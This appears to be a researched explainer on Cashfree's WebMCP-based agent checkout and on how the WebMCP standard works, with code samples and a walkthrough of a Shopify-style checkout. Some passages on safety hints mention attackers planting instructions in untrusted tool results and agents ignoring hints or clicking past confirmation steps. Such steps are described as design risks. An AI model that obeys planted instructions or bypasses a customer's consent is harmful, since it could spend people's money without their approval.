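# Cashfree's Checkout for Agents and the WebMCP standard

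## What Cashfree launched in November 2026

On 6 November 2026, the Indian payments company Cashfree added a feature called Checkout for Agents to its online payment page. The feature is for AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that carry out tasks for a person, such as ordering goods. Agents can now call a set of defined actions on the page instead of having to read the screen and click. The customer still approves the payment. Cashfree built the feature on WebMCP, a web standard that engineers at Google and Microsoft have proposed. WebMCP lets a page register actions for an agent in the browser to call.

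Hindustan Times covered the launch that morning in *As AI agents go shopping, Cashfree wants to link intent and payments* (2026). Business Standard followed that evening with *Cashfree makes its checkout readable for AI agents to speed up payments* (2026), which included a company statement and a quotation from Cashfree co-founder Reeju Datta. Most public information about the launch comes from that statement and is therefore the company's own account of its product.

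Cashfree told Business Standard that it was rolling the feature out to all its merchants, who would need no new integration or engineering work. Datta said the company had spoken to more than 50 founders building AI agents, and called WebMCP "the clearest way to solve this for every merchant on Cashfree at once". The number of conversations suggests that people who build agents do have trouble with payment pages. But they also have the most to gain from an easier page, and the figure doesn't show how many agents use Cashfree's checkout each day.

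Cashfree promised that agents would reach the payment in fewer steps and would be less likely to stall or fill in the wrong field. For merchants, it said, orders that come through an agent would be more likely to end in a payment instead of an abandoned page. The comparison is presumably with orders from an agent that has to click through the checkout, but the report gives no completion rate for either kind. Cashfree also said that merchants would be able to tell agent-assisted payments from those a customer makes directly, because the browser marks an agent's actions.

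### The company and its payment page

Cashfree Payments is based in Bengaluru and marked its tenth anniversary in January 2026, when it bought back share options from more than 400 employees. According to Cashfree's *Newsroom*, it raised $53 million in February 2025 in a round led by the games company Krafton. Akash Sinha, another co-founder, is chief executive. The company sells businesses several services, including outgoing payments and identity checks, but this report concerns its service for collecting money from online shoppers.

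In that role Cashfree is a payment aggregator, a company that collects customers' payments on behalf of merchants and is regulated by India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India. Almost all small online shops use an aggregator rather than make their own arrangements with banks and card networks. The aggregator offers the shop's customers all the usual ways to pay, receives the money and passes it on to the shop, minus a fee, usually after a day or more.

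Many shops also leave the payment page to the aggregator. This is called a hosted checkout, and the shop sends the customer to a page run by the payments company to pay. One attraction is security, because the shop never handles the card number. Anyone who does handle card numbers has to comply with PCI DSS, the card industry's security standard. Cashfree's *Adding payments to your MCP app in 5 minutes* explains that in a traditional app, the aggregator's software or hosted page takes on that work.

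Cashfree could promise every merchant a new feature with no work on their side because it owns the hosted page's code. A single change to that code reaches every shop that sends customers to the page.

The feature applies to Cashfree's hosted checkout page, a limit that the phrase "all its merchants" omits. On its product page, Cashfree lists the feature as "WebMCP on Hosted Checkout", marks it as live, and says merchants get it by default. A shop that uses its own payment form and passes the details to Cashfree in the background would presumably gain nothing, because its customers never see the hosted page. Neither the launch report nor the product page gives the number of merchants on either arrangement.

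Cashfree's new actions also cover only the last page of an order, after the shopper leaves the merchant's own site. An agent may therefore still have to click through the merchant's pages to find the product, add it to the cart and enter the delivery address.

### From cart to confirmation

Suppose a customer has put ₹900 of groceries in an online cart and presses "pay". The shop's server first sends Cashfree the amount and some order details, and Cashfree creates a matching order in its own system. The customer's browser then opens the hosted checkout, which shows the amount and a list of payment methods. For payments through WhatsApp, Meta's *WhatsApp Business Platform* also has the merchant create an order at Cashfree first.

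Many customers will choose UPI (Unified Payments Interface), India's system for instant payments between bank accounts. On a phone, the checkout opens a UPI app the customer already has. On a computer, it typically shows a QR code to scan with the phone. Either way, the app shows the payee and the ₹900, the customer enters their secret UPI PIN in the app, and the money moves within seconds. The customer never types the PIN into the shop's page or the checkout.

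Paying by card takes more typing because the customer enters the card number, expiry date and security code. The issuing bank then asks for further proof, commonly a one-time code sent to the customer's phone. With net banking, the customer picks a bank from a list, goes to that bank's site, logs in and approves the payment.

After the bank responds, Cashfree sends the browser back to the shop's site, which shows a confirmation. Cashfree also notifies the shop's server directly, so the shop learns of the payment even if the customer has closed the window. The shop can then send out the groceries, and it receives the money later, with Cashfree's next transfer.

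A person does all this in about a minute and hardly notices the page. The page is designed for someone who can see at a glance which of several numbers is the total and who has a phone nearby.

### Why an agent stalls there

Checkout for Agents serves browser agents, which are AI agents that act inside a web browser, on the same pages a person would see. In Shopify's *Shipping WebMCP tools for storefronts and Checkout* (2026), the engineer Yoav Weiss describes this and two other ways for an agent to buy something. The agent can also send requests straight to the merchant's server, or show a piece of the merchant's checkout inside its own chat window. Weiss calls the browser route co-browsing, since the agent and user share a session on the real site. The browser may run on the user's machine or in the cloud, and the agent may do most of the work in the background until it needs the user's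 attention.

Business Standard links the launch of Checkout for Agents to the spread of personal agents such as Instinct and Grok Bot, which handle tasks from ordering groceries to booking travel and are quickly gaining users in India. The newspaper does not report that either agent can use Cashfree's new actions.

Without defined actions, a browser agent operates a page much as a person does. Mastercard's *Level 1 Agentic Commerce*, a guide for merchants, describes agents that navigate pages, fill in forms and complete the standard checkout "exactly as human users do". In this technique, called browser automation, the agent takes a screenshot or reads either the page's code or the simplified outline that browsers prepare for screen readers. The language model chooses one step, such as clicking a button, and the software carries it out. The page then changes, so the agent has to look at it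 again before choosing the next step.

For the grocery order, the agent might start at the checkout by looking for the amount. The page shows several figures (the price of the goods, a discount, a delivery charge and the total), and the agent has to pick the right one. It then looks for the payment methods. Choosing net banking opens a new list of banks, so the agent captures the page again and searches the list. If the page asks for a phone number, the agent must find the right box and enter the number there.

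Any of these rounds can go wrong. The model may read the pre-discount price, or click where a button was before the page moved. If an unexpected screen appears next, the agent may repeat the click or hand the unpaid order back to a customer who thought it was complete. Hindustan Times also reports that agents often struggle to choose a payment option and fill in fields.

Weiss calls browser automation slow and expensive, and says users often end up watching an agent work through a page more slowly than they would have themselves. Weiss also objects that many checkouts may finalise a sale only after the buyer explicitly consents, but a page of text and buttons has no agreed way to signal that an agent must stop and fetch the buyer. Even an agent with a better model could therefore click past that point.

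The expense comes from tokens, the units of text in which a language model's work is measured and billed. A token is often a short word or a piece of a longer one. Screenshots and page code count as well, so the bill grows every time the agent looks at the page again. Business Standard notes that some personal agents are free or have a free tier, while others already charge, often in proportion to the tokens they use. Cashfree expects the cost of each task to affect what users pay as more agents move to paid plans, and it said WebMCP could cut the tokens for a checkout by more than 40 per cent.

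Cashfree has only briefly described what the agent gets in place of all this looking and clicking. According to its product page, agents can "read the order and bring up payment without stalling". Those two abilities address the two difficulties in the grocery example, finding the amount and getting to a payment method. Cashfree also states that the shopper approves with a UPI PIN and that every payment goes through the same fraud and risk checks as any other. The page has no list of the actions and no figure for how often agents stalled on the old page. The stalling is easy to believe given how browser automation works, but Cashfree has given outsiders no way to judge how large the problem was on its own checkout.

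### Was Cashfree the first in India?

Cashfree can at most be the first Indian payments company to use WebMCP, because companies elsewhere used it earlier. Shopify, the Canadian company whose software runs online shops, added WebMCP actions to its storefronts in August 2026 and to its checkout in September. In *How Stripe is designing Checkout for AI agents*, published on 22 September, Mecozzi and Kaliski (2026), who work at the American payments company Stripe, described how Stripe had used WebMCP to speed up purchases by agents in the browser. PayPal said in *WebMCP is here* (2026), published on 16 September, that it was building WebMCP support into its merchant network.

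That narrower claim is hard to trace to a source. It does not appear in Business Standard's launch report, although the report draws on the company's statement. Neither Cashfree's product page nor the headline and summary of the Hindustan Times article make the claim about WebMCP.

Cashfree's product page entry does not claim a first for WebMCP, which is a little surprising because the company often makes such claims. In its newsroom, Cashfree calls itself the first Indian fintech to support more than 140 currencies on an international payment gateway, and one of the first to accept Apple Pay on international cards. In October 2025 it counted itself among the first Indian fintechs to offer AI-native payments for merchants' agents. In February 2026 Cashfree (2026) announced "India's first ever payments extension" for AI chat applications, called Cashfree Here. The product page also has the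 slogan "We moved first", but the line beneath it is about payments inside chats and a voice service for failed payments. Cashfree might have been expected to make a similar claim for WebMCP if it was sure it was first, but the entry is only a few lines long, so the omission may not mean much.

The other way to test the claim is to look at Cashfree's rivals. Several Indian payments companies advertise support for MCP, the Model Context Protocol, the earlier standard by which AI models call tools, usually on a server. An MCP service does not put any actions on a checkout page. Inc42's *Smart Pay*, for example, describes how Razorpay, a large competitor of Cashfree, let merchants create payment links and fetch orders through assistants such as Claude. This helps the shop's staff but not a browser agent stuck on a payment page.

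Given that distinction, the rivals' own publicity is consistent with Cashfree being first. Razorpay's *Agentic Payments Suite*, an undated product page, lists more than 40 tools and interfaces for AI and a UPI method for spending within a limit that the customer has approved in advance. It does not mention WebMCP. PayU launched a platform called Agent HQ in September. Business Today's *PayU enables Indian merchants to sell through ChatGPT, Claude, WhatsApp* (2026) describes it as a way for small businesses to sell through AI assistants and WhatsApp, and the summary does not mention WebMCP either. Paytm promotes a card checkout that it calls agentic and names MCP as the standard for developers.

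None of this proves that Cashfree was first. A payments company can add WebMCP actions to its page without telling anyone, since human customers would see no difference, and marketing copy often lags behind the product. Juspay and PhonePe, two other large Indian payments companies, would need the same scrutiny. Opening each company's live checkout in a browser that supports WebMCP would show whether the page registers any actions today, but not who had them on 6 November. For now, it is safe to call Cashfree an early Indian adopter, but calling it the first would require better evidence.

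The launch report and the product page also give no count of the payments agents have made through the new actions, and neither names a merchant that has received one. If the browser marks an agent's actions, as Cashfree says, the company should be able to count agent-assisted payments and publish the number. On 24 November, Business Standard's *Cashfree launches wallet that lets AI agents make payments for users* (2026) reported the company's next launch, a prepaid wallet from which personal agents can pay bills.

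## How WebMCP lets a web page offer actions to an AI agent

In WebMCP, a page registers each action as a tool with a name, a description and a list of permitted inputs. On a payment page, one tool might return the total to pay.

The page looks the same to the customer. An agent that finds no suitable tool can still read the screen and click, as it would on any other site. The *WebMCP* explainer presents tools as an addition to the human interface and rules out replacing it. It also says that WebMCP is not intended for agents that run with no human oversight. The Web Machine Learning Community Group is working on the proposal at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops many of the web's standards.

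### Registering a tool

As a page loads, before any agent has made a request, its JavaScript (the code that runs inside a web page) calls a browser function named `registerTool`. *Imperative API* (Klepper and Beaufort, 2026) documents the current format for Google's Chrome browser. The code below uses that format for the ₹900 grocery order, with an invented tool because Cashfree has not published its own.

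```js
await document.modelContext.registerTool({
  name: "get_order_amount",
  title: "Read the order amount",
  description: "Returns the total the customer has to pay for this order.",
  inputSchema: {
    type: "object",
    properties: {
      include_breakdown: {
        type: "boolean",
        description: "Also return goods, discount and delivery charge."
      }
    }
  },
  annotations: { readOnlyHint: true },
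  execute: async ({ include_breakdown }) => {
    // "order" is the page's own record of the purchase
    const result = { amount: order.total, currency: "INR" };
    if (include_breakdown) result.breakdown = order.breakdown;
    return result;
  }
});
```

The fields work as follows:

- `name` is the identifier an agent uses to call the tool. It can have up to 128 characters (letters, digits, underscores, hyphens and full stops), and no two tools on a page can share one.
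- `title` is an optional label for people, which the browser can show in its own menus and messages.
- `description` explains in ordinary language what the tool does. The language model relies on it to decide when to call the tool.
- `inputSchema` is the input schema, the machine-readable statement of what inputs the tool accepts. It uses JSON Schema, a common notation for describing data. This tool has one optional input, which must be true or false.
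- `execute` is the function that the browser runs when an agent calls the tool.
- `annotations` contains hints about the tool's effects and output. The hint here is that the tool only reads information.

From Chrome 159, a page can also add an `outputSchema`, which describes the result in the same notation. Klepper and Beaufort advise leaving it out when the result is obvious, because every extra line adds tokens for the agent's model to process.

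A badly described tool can bring back some of the guesswork that tools are meant to remove. If a checkout has one tool for the total and another for the price before discount, and describes both as returning "the amount", the model may well pick the wrong one. Chrome for Developers (2026) recommends keeping a tool's description under 500 characters and its name under 30. In October, W3C's Technical Architecture Group (TAG), which reviews new web features, pointed out in *Incubation* (2026) that success with WebMCP still depends on the model, the schema and the wording of the descriptions.

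### Finding and calling it

A browser agent finds the tools in a snapshot that the browser takes for it, called an observation, rather than by running code in the page. The observation contains the tool definitions and often a screenshot. The Web Machine Learning Community Group's specification, *WebMCP*, in a draft from about May 2026, lets each browser decide when to take the snapshot and in what format to pass the tools to the language model.

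If a checkout page has to fetch the merchant's accepted payment methods from a server, it may register some tools a second or two after it opens, and an agent that checks for tools before then will miss them. From Chrome 160, a page can call `waitForToolsUntil` to make agents wait until registration is complete. The wait ends after at most 10 seconds, so a broken page cannot delay an agent indefinitely.

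The language model then picks a tool and writes the inputs. For the grocery order, it might call `get_order_amount` with `include_breakdown` set to true. The schema of a tool for choosing a payment method could allow only "upi", "card" and "netbanking", so the agent wouldn't have to search the page for the right button.

The May draft is less clear about who checks that an agent's inputs fit the schema. It has the browser store the schema as text but includes no step that compares the inputs with it. A payment page would be wise to check the inputs itself, as it presumably does with anything a person types.

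Next, the browser runs the tool's `execute` function inside the page. The function can use whatever the page's other scripts can use, including the code behind the buttons, so a developer can often turn an existing feature into a tool with little new code. The function also doesn't depend on the page's layout. Klepper and Kulikowski (2026) note in *When to use WebMCP and MCP* that a company can redesign its page without stopping the agent from using it.

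When the function finishes, the agent receives what it returned. In the example, that would be:

```json
{
  "amount": 900,
  "currency": "INR",
  "breakdown": { "goods": 950, "discount": -100, "delivery": 50 }
}
```

Each number has a label, so the agent is unlikely to confuse the ₹950 of goods with the ₹900 to pay. A result can also include a notice that a person has to step in. Weiss writes that Shopify's tools return such requirements in their responses to agents.

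When a customer chooses net banking, the browser leaves for the bank's site, and the checkout page and its tools disappear, possibly before the tool's function has returned anything. A script that calls a tool through Chrome's `executeTool` function gets an empty value, `null`, when this happens. The Community Group's explainer lists how to handle responses when the page changes as an open question. An agent may have to look at the new page to find out where it is.

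The list of tools can change while the page is open. For instance, once the customer has paid, a checkout could remove its tool for choosing a payment method and add one for reading the receipt. The user or the agent can cancel a tool call that is still running. The page then receives a cancellation signal and can stop any remaining work, but this would not by itself recall a request that had already reached a bank.

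### Tools made from HTML forms

JavaScript registration is the more flexible of WebMCP's two forms, which the documentation calls imperative. In the other form, called declarative, a developer adds a few attributes to an ordinary HTML form and the browser builds the tool from it. A field for the customer's phone number could look like this:

```html
<form toolname="set_phone_number"
      tooldescription="Enters the customer's phone number for this payment.">
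  <label for="phone">Mobile number</label>
  <input type="tel" id="phone" name="phone" required>
  <button type="submit">Continue</button>
</form>
```

The first two attributes supply the tool's name and description. The browser works out the input schema from the fields, so this tool has one required input called `phone`. *Declarative API* (Klepper and Beaufort, 2026) explains that the browser takes each input's description from the field's label unless the developer writes one in `toolparamdescription`. A drop-down menu becomes a list of permitted values.

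When an agent calls the tool, the browser brings the form into view and fills it in. By default, it does not submit the form. According to the *declarative api explainer*, the browser moves the focus to the submit button, and the agent should tell the customer to check the form and submit it. A developer who wants the agent to submit the form without this check adds the attribute `toolautosubmit`.

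By default, a payment form pauses for the customer with no extra code. But an agent that can also click on the page could presumably press the button itself, and the instruction to involve the user depends on the agent following it.

Developers have so far used JavaScript far more than forms to register tools. Dominic Farolino, a Google engineer who works on the proposal, told the W3C TAG in August that websites in Chrome's trial had registered JavaScript tools about 172 million times and form tools about 20,000 times. These figures count registrations, so a busy site that registers ten tools on every page load adds heavily to the total, but the gap is too wide for a few busy sites alone to explain.

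Some TAG members would have preferred the opposite order. Matthew Atkinson argued that new web features normally start with a simple declarative version, which is more predictable and easier to make private, and that form tools are limited to a narrower, safer kind of task. Farolino replied that many tasks don't fit a form, such as filtering the products on a page or adding an overlay in a picture editor. A checkout involves both kinds of task: entering a phone number suits a form, but reading the total doesn't, because there is nothing to fill in. Cashfree has not said which version it uses.

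### What a merchant can learn about the agent

According to Business Standard, Cashfree says merchants can tell agent-assisted payments apart when the agent uses Cashfree's WebMCP tools. For form tools, Chrome adds an `agentInvoked` property to the form's submit event and sets it to true if an agent triggered the event. For JavaScript tools, a call to the tool's `execute` function is evidence of an agent, since a customer pressing buttons does not normally trigger it.

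The condition in Cashfree's claim matters because an agent can click through the page without using the tools. It then leaves no WebMCP mark, so its payment could look like one the customer made directly. A count based on tool calls would therefore tend to miss some agent-assisted payments.

A tool call also does not identify the agent that made it to the merchant. Weiss raised this at a meeting of the Community Group on 20 August, recorded in W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2026). Developers want to know which agents their customers use so that they can test with them. Weiss suggested that this might need something like the text browsers send to identify themselves to websites, but the group left the matter open.

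### How it differs from MCP

WebMCP is easy to confuse by name with MCP, the standard that Razorpay and other Indian payments companies already advertise. Both let an agent call named tools with described inputs. The main difference is where the tools are, as Klepper and Kulikowski explain. The table below condenses their comparison.

| | MCP | WebMCP |
|---|---|---|
| Where the tool's code runs | On a server | In the open web page |
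| When an agent can call it | At any time, if the server is running | Until the customer closes or leaves the page |
| How it gets access to an account | With a separate login | Through the session the customer already has |
| How the agent finds it | The user or the app adds the server | The page registers it |
| What it can offer | Tools, resources and prompts | Tools only |

For a payment, the session is probably the most useful difference. During a session, a website recognises a particular customer's browser, usually because the customer has logged in or, on a hosted checkout, because the shop has sent them there with an order. The page has already loaded the ₹900 order, so a tool on that page can return the amount without needing an order number or a secret key from the agent. An MCP server would first have to identify the order and check that the agent was allowed to see it.

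The agent also has the customer's access in that session. If the page recognises a returning customer and shows a saved card, a tool could let the agent select it without another login. This is convenient, but it means the page's developer has to choose carefully which actions to offer.

WebMCP tools are part of the page, so an agent has to visit a site to find out whether it has any. Chrome for Developers (2026) lists this among WebMCP's limitations. The limitation matters more to a shop that wants agents to find it than to Cashfree, because the agent reaches Cashfree's page anyway when the customer is ready to pay.

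Patrick Brosset, who works on Microsoft's Edge browser, divides MCP into three layers in *WebMCP updates clarifications and next steps* (2026). The first contains what is offered, such as tools, the second governs how the two sides communicate, and the third carries the messages. WebMCP uses only the first layer and leaves the others to the browser. From that layer it takes only tools, omitting MCP's "resources" (data for the model to read) and "prompts" (ready-made instructions).

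Brosset also writes that the browser translates a page's tools into MCP's format for the agent. The May draft, however, allows a browser to use MCP, a private format or any suitable alternative, so a page could offer WebMCP tools to an agent without any MCP messages passing between them.

The Community Group considered putting MCP itself into the browser but decided against it. MCP has no concept of browser permissions, separate websites or tabs that open and close, and it is still changing, while web pages need functions that keep working for years. The TAG finds the name WebMCP misleading because the standard doesn't put MCP itself in the browser, and asked in October whether there was still time to change it to something like "Tools".

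### Hints that an agent may follow

Some of WebMCP's safety features are only information for the agent. A page attaches them to a tool as annotations, which default to false.

The `readOnlyHint` annotation in the grocery example means that the tool changes nothing. An agent can use it to decide that it doesn't need the customer's permission to read the amount, but might need it to choose a payment method.

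`untrustedContentHint` means the result contains text the page's owner cannot vouch for, such as customer reviews. The agent should handle this text with more caution, because an attacker may have planted instructions in it. On a payment company's page, this text might include product names or notes from the merchant.

The most relevant hint for payments is `consequentialHint`, which marks actions that are significant or impossible to reverse, and Chrome for Developers gives transferring money as an example. A tool that submits a payment should set it so that the agent or the browser can ask the customer to confirm before the tool runs. The hint is newer than the May draft, which has only `readOnlyHint` and `untrustedContentHint`. A fourth annotation, `debugging`, marks tools meant for developers, which a shopping agent can ignore.

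All four are claims that a page makes about its own tools. A developer could mark a payment tool as read-only, by mistake or on purpose. An agent may also ignore a correct hint. Sarah Drasner, who spoke for the proposal in the TAG's August discussion, acknowledged that a safeguard such as the read-only hint relies on the agent to act on it properly. A browser could go further and refuse to run any tool marked consequential until the customer confirms. Klepper and Beaufort say that the hint allows browsers to do this, but they don't say that browsers must.

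The design has also included `requestUserInteraction`, which lets the page itself ask for confirmation. *WebMCP API Proposal* (Walderman, Nolan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a tool that buys a product. Partway through, the tool's function pauses and asks the customer to click OK or Cancel. If the customer cancels, the function ends with an error before making the purchase. This is stronger than a hint because the page's own code waits for the answer, so an agent cannot skip the question by ignoring an annotation.

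Developers cannot rely on `requestUserInteraction` yet. The May draft has only a note to fill in later the steps a browser should follow for it. Google's security guidance, last updated in September, still refers to the function as part of the draft. But the November documentation does not mention it, and shows only the cancellation signal where a tool's function used to receive `requestUserInteraction`. A page can still show its own ordinary confirmation box, but an agent that can click might click that as well.

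### Rules that the browser enforces

The browser enforces other protections regardless of how the agent behaves. It offers WebMCP only to pages with a secure connection and rejects tools with invalid or duplicate names. It also keeps websites apart using the web's existing concept of an origin, which is roughly a site's address and connection type.

Suppose a shop at shop.example displays a payment form from pay.example in a frame, which is a page shown inside another page. Because the two have different origins, the browser does not let the frame register tools by default, and any attempt fails with an error. The shop can lift this restriction by adding `allow="tools"` to the frame.

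Even then, the shop's own scripts cannot see or call the payment form's tools. To allow this, pay.example has to name the shop's origin in a setting called `exposedTo` when it registers each tool, and the shop has to name pay.example when it requests tools. Google advises caution even with tools that only read data, since a list of a customer's favourite products is still personal information. Cashfree's hosted checkout avoids most of these issues when it opens as its own page, because it can then register tools without anyone's permission and other websites cannot see them unless Cashfree allows it.

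The largest gap in this isolation is the agent itself. The browser's built-in agent can see a page's tools by default, whatever `exposedTo` contains, and the Community Group is only considering a setting to change that. The agent can also carry information from one site to another. Farolino told the TAG that no web function can stop an agent from reading someone's email and typing personal details into the wrong website, and that other parts of the system have to solve this problem.

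Another gap is protection from scripts within the same page. Many shops load code from other companies, for advertising or customer chat, and the browser treats it as part of the shop's page. Protecting tools from such scripts was on the Community Group's agenda in April, according to minutes from W3C (2026). In the meantime, a payment page can reduce the risk by loading as little outside code as possible.

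### Where the proposal came from and how it changed

The WebMCP proposal was already public in 2025. Walderman and colleagues, two of them at Microsoft and three at Google, dated it 13 August of that year. They thanked two other developers, Alex Nahas and Jason McGhee, for sharing experience from related work, so the idea is older than the proposal. When Checkout for Agents launched, Business Standard reported that Google and Microsoft engineers had proposed WebMCP "earlier this year", meaning 2026. That date may come from confusing the proposal with Google's early preview for Chrome, which Brosset was discussing as recent news in February 2026.

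The design has changed a good deal since. According to Brosset, pages originally reached the functions through the object `window.agent`, which later became `navigator.modelContext`. The 2025 proposal also included `provideContext`, a function that replaced a page's whole list of tools at once. The April 2026 draft of the Web Machine Learning Community Group's *WebMCP* no longer had that function, and pages registered tools one at a time. That draft still used `navigator.modelContext` and left the section on form tools unwritten. The May draft added `exposedTo` and the permission for frames, but the form section was still empty.

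The location soon changed again. `navigator` stands for the browser, while `document` stands for the open page. Tools belong to a page, but the browser sometimes keeps the same `navigator` object when one page replaces another, so it would have had to clear out the old tools itself. On 18 May 2026, Farolino asked the TAG whether to move the functions. Christian Liebel replied for the group two days later in W3C TAG's *How should `Document`-scoped objects interact with `window.navigator`?* (2026) and recommended `document.modelContext`. Farolino then removed the old location from Chromium, the open-source code on which Chrome is built, as Mozilla's *Sync PR 61186* records. Code copied from the April draft will therefore fail in a current version of Chrome.

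More changes are likely. The drafts carry a notice that WebMCP is not a W3C standard and is not on the W3C standards track. In its interim comments of 26 October, the W3C TAG saw value in the proposal but worried that tools create a description of the page that only agents can see. Customers might have to ask the agent which tools a page has, and a site could in time offer functions that people cannot reach. Some members also feared that developers would have less reason to build pages that work well with screen readers. The TAG had not agreed on how serious each concern was, but said they should be addressed before WebMCP ships.

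Cashfree did not wait for that and launched its feature eleven days after the comments. If the design changes again, the company may have to rewrite the code that registers its tools.

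## A checkout carried out by an agent, step by step

Cashfree's product page doesn't list names or input schemas for its tools. A July version of Cashfree's documentation for AI developers covers an MCP server, a toolkit for building agents and Cashfree Here, but not WebMCP. That version is from four months before the launch, so Cashfree may have published a developer page since, although Business Standard doesn't mention one.

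Shopify has documented its checkout tools in much more detail than Cashfree has, so this section uses Shopify's as the example. Shopify's *Carts and checkout for agents* lists the five tools below. The right-hand column is a guess at Cashfree's equivalents, based on what the company has said about its page and how people in India usually pay.

| Shopify's tool | What it does at Shopify | Likely equivalent at Cashfree (inferred) |
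|---|---|---|
| `get_checkout` | Reads the checkout, or the receipt after the purchase | A tool that reads the order |
| `update_checkout` | Replaces contact details, delivery, discount codes and payment | A tool that selects a payment method |
| `complete_checkout` | Places the order after the buyer confirms it | Perhaps none, because the customer's UPI PIN completes the payment |
| `navigate_checkout` | Moves between the steps of a three-page checkout | Perhaps none |
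| `navigate_to_storefront` | Leaves the checkout and returns to the shop | Perhaps a way to go back without paying |

Suppose a customer has asked an agent in their laptop's browser to buy the ₹900 of groceries, and wants to pay by UPI.

### Arriving from the shop

The agent starts on the shop's page with items in the cart. On a Shopify store, it can call `proceed_to_checkout`, which checks that the cart isn't empty and opens the checkout. On a site without tools, it clicks "pay" as a person would. If the shop uses Cashfree, the browser then opens the hosted checkout.

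The agent is now on a new page with its own tools, and any tools the shop offered are gone. Shopify's *Web MCP tools* recommends listening for `toolchange`, a browser signal that the list of tools has changed, and fetching the list again after every move between pages. An agent that skips this may try to call a tool from the page it has just left.

In a browser that doesn't support WebMCP, the checkout opens normally but the agent finds no tools. An empty list can also mean that the agent looked too soon, so it's worth looking again before giving up. For example, storekit, whose pages take food orders online, checks that the browser supports WebMCP and then waits until the customer can use the page before fetching the tools.

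If there are still no tools, Shopify wants the agent to hand the checkout to the buyer. Cashfree has not said whether the agent should do the same or click through the page.

### Reading the order

Shopify's `get_checkout` needs no order number because it reads whichever checkout is open in the tab. The result includes a status and a list of messages about anything that still needs attention. Both follow the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a common format for purchases by agents. The *Checkout Capability* section of that protocol defines the statuses:

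- `incomplete`: something is missing or wrong, and the agent should try to fix it.
- `requires_escalation`: the buyer has to step in, or the checkout needs information that the agent cannot supply through its tools.
- `ready_for_complete`: the checkout has everything it needs.
- `complete_in_progress`: the shop is processing the order.
- `completed`: the order has gone through.
- `canceled`: the checkout is invalid or has expired.

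For the groceries, Cashfree's tool would presumably return the ₹900 total and perhaps the payment methods the shop accepts. A careful agent would compare the total with what the customer agreed to in the shop. If the shop has added a delivery charge the customer didn't expect, this is a good moment to ask the customer about it.

The agent probably can't correct the order at this step. Cashfree receives the amount from the shop's server, and it would be odd to let an agent in the customer's browser change it. Shopify's `update_checkout` ignores any change to the items, so an agent there has to return to the storefront to swap one.

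The order can also expire while the agent waits for the customer. Payment companies commonly let unpaid orders lapse, so if the customer takes two hours to answer a question about the delivery charge, a tool that worked earlier may return an error. Shopify's browser tools never return the `canceled` status, so an agent there has to recognise the problem some other way. At Cashfree, the agent would have to go back to the shop and press "pay" again, because the shop's server creates the orders.

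### Choosing how to pay

The agent next passes on the customer's choice of UPI, and a phone number if the page asks for one. On Shopify, the agent sends this kind of information through `update_checkout`, which also accepts details that only some purchases need, such as a personal customs code for parcels to South Korea. The agent reads the field's definition, asks the buyer for the value and submits it.

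Cashfree said its feature would make agents less likely to fill in the wrong field. That is plausible, since an agent that sends a value labelled `phone` doesn't have to find the right box on the screen. But the agent can still send the wrong value. Shopify runs its checkout's usual validation on whatever the agent submits, and this kind of validation will catch a phone number with a missing digit but not a complete number that belongs to someone else. The agent's changes appear on the page the buyer sees, so an attentive buyer can spot the mistake before paying.

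Shopify warns that `update_cart`, one of its server tools, replaces the whole cart and removes any field that the agent omits. Its description of `update_checkout` also uses the word "replace", so an agent changing only the phone number should probably resend the other contact details.

A tool call can also fail because of its input format, even when nothing is wrong with the purchase. In Chrome 153, a call to a Shopify tool failed if the agent sent its inputs as a JavaScript object instead of a text string. Chrome planned to accept objects from version 155 and phase out strings. An agent's developer has to keep up with such changes while the standard is experimental.

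A card payment would need a different arrangement because somebody has to enter the card number. Cashfree says that customers enter card details in a sealed-off frame and that the AI model never receives them. But that statement covers all its agent products, most of which work inside a chat, and Cashfree doesn't explain how it would apply to a browser agent that takes screenshots of the hosted page.

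### Bringing up the payment and handing over

Cashfree's phrase "bring up payment" most likely means the agent gets the page to show the UPI QR code for the customer to scan.

The agent should not have to type the amount or the payee at this point. In Meta's instructions for Cashfree payments on WhatsApp, a sample UPI link contains the payee's UPI address and name, a reference number, the amount and the currency. If the hosted checkout builds its QR codes similarly, all of this comes from the order.

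Cashfree also states that the AI "cannot start, change, or confirm a payment on its own" and that every transaction has a logged signal of the user's approval. This fits with "bring up payment" only if showing the QR code doesn't count as starting a payment. That reading is reasonable because no money moves until the customer approves.

The handover can fail because the customer isn't there. An agent working in the background has to get the customer's attention, and the code may expire first. If the browser runs in the cloud, the customer may not see the page at all, and the agent would have to send them the code or a link. Cashfree has not described either case.

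Shopify keeps the buyer and the agent in the same tab. When the checkout requires a login to Shop Pay (Shopify's payment service), an extra payment check or an order review, the buyer completes it on the page. The agent then fetches the list of tools again and calls `get_checkout` to check the checkout's status.

### Finding out whether the payment worked

After a successful payment, Cashfree sends the browser back to the shop. Cashfree's tools are no longer available there, so the agent has to read the confirmation on the shop's own site, by looking at the screen if the shop has no tools. Shopify, by contrast, runs both the checkout and the "Thank you" page, so the agent can call `get_checkout` once more to get the receipt.

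If the customer enters the wrong PIN or has too little money in the account, the order stays unpaid. The agent can then offer another payment method if the checkout is still open. An unclear result is harder to handle. The bank may have taken the ₹900 while the page is still waiting for confirmation, and an agent that assumes the payment failed might request a second one. The customer would have to approve that too, but many people would if their agent told them the first attempt had failed.

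Merchants can confirm a payment from the message Cashfree sends to their server, which is a better source than the page. For payments on WhatsApp, Meta tells merchants to rely on this message for the final status, even though WhatsApp sends its own signal when a payment is complete. A browser agent doesn't receive the message, but it can check the customer's order history at the shop. Shopify offers a tool called `manage_orders` that opens the order history page.

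### How Shopify, PayPal and Stripe divide the work

All three foreign companies keep the customer involved, but their agents stop at different points.

| | What the agent does | What the customer does | What the merchant does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopify | Fills in the checkout and places the order | Confirms the order and handles logins and payment checks | Nothing on most storefronts |
| PayPal | Finds the product, fills the cart and starts the checkout | Signs in, chooses how to pay, reviews and approves | Decides whether to turn the feature on |
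| Stripe | Goes through the checkout page | Approves the purchase, if paying with Link | Uses Stripe Checkout |
| Cashfree | Reads the order and brings up the payment | Approves with a UPI PIN | Nothing on the hosted checkout |

Shopify lets the agent go further than PayPal does. The agent makes the last call, `complete_checkout`, but only after the buyer has confirmed. UCP's *Checkout Capability* similarly requires the user to finalise the purchase by hand in a trusted interface, unless the shop supports the AP2 Mandates extension, which carries proof of the user's authorisation.

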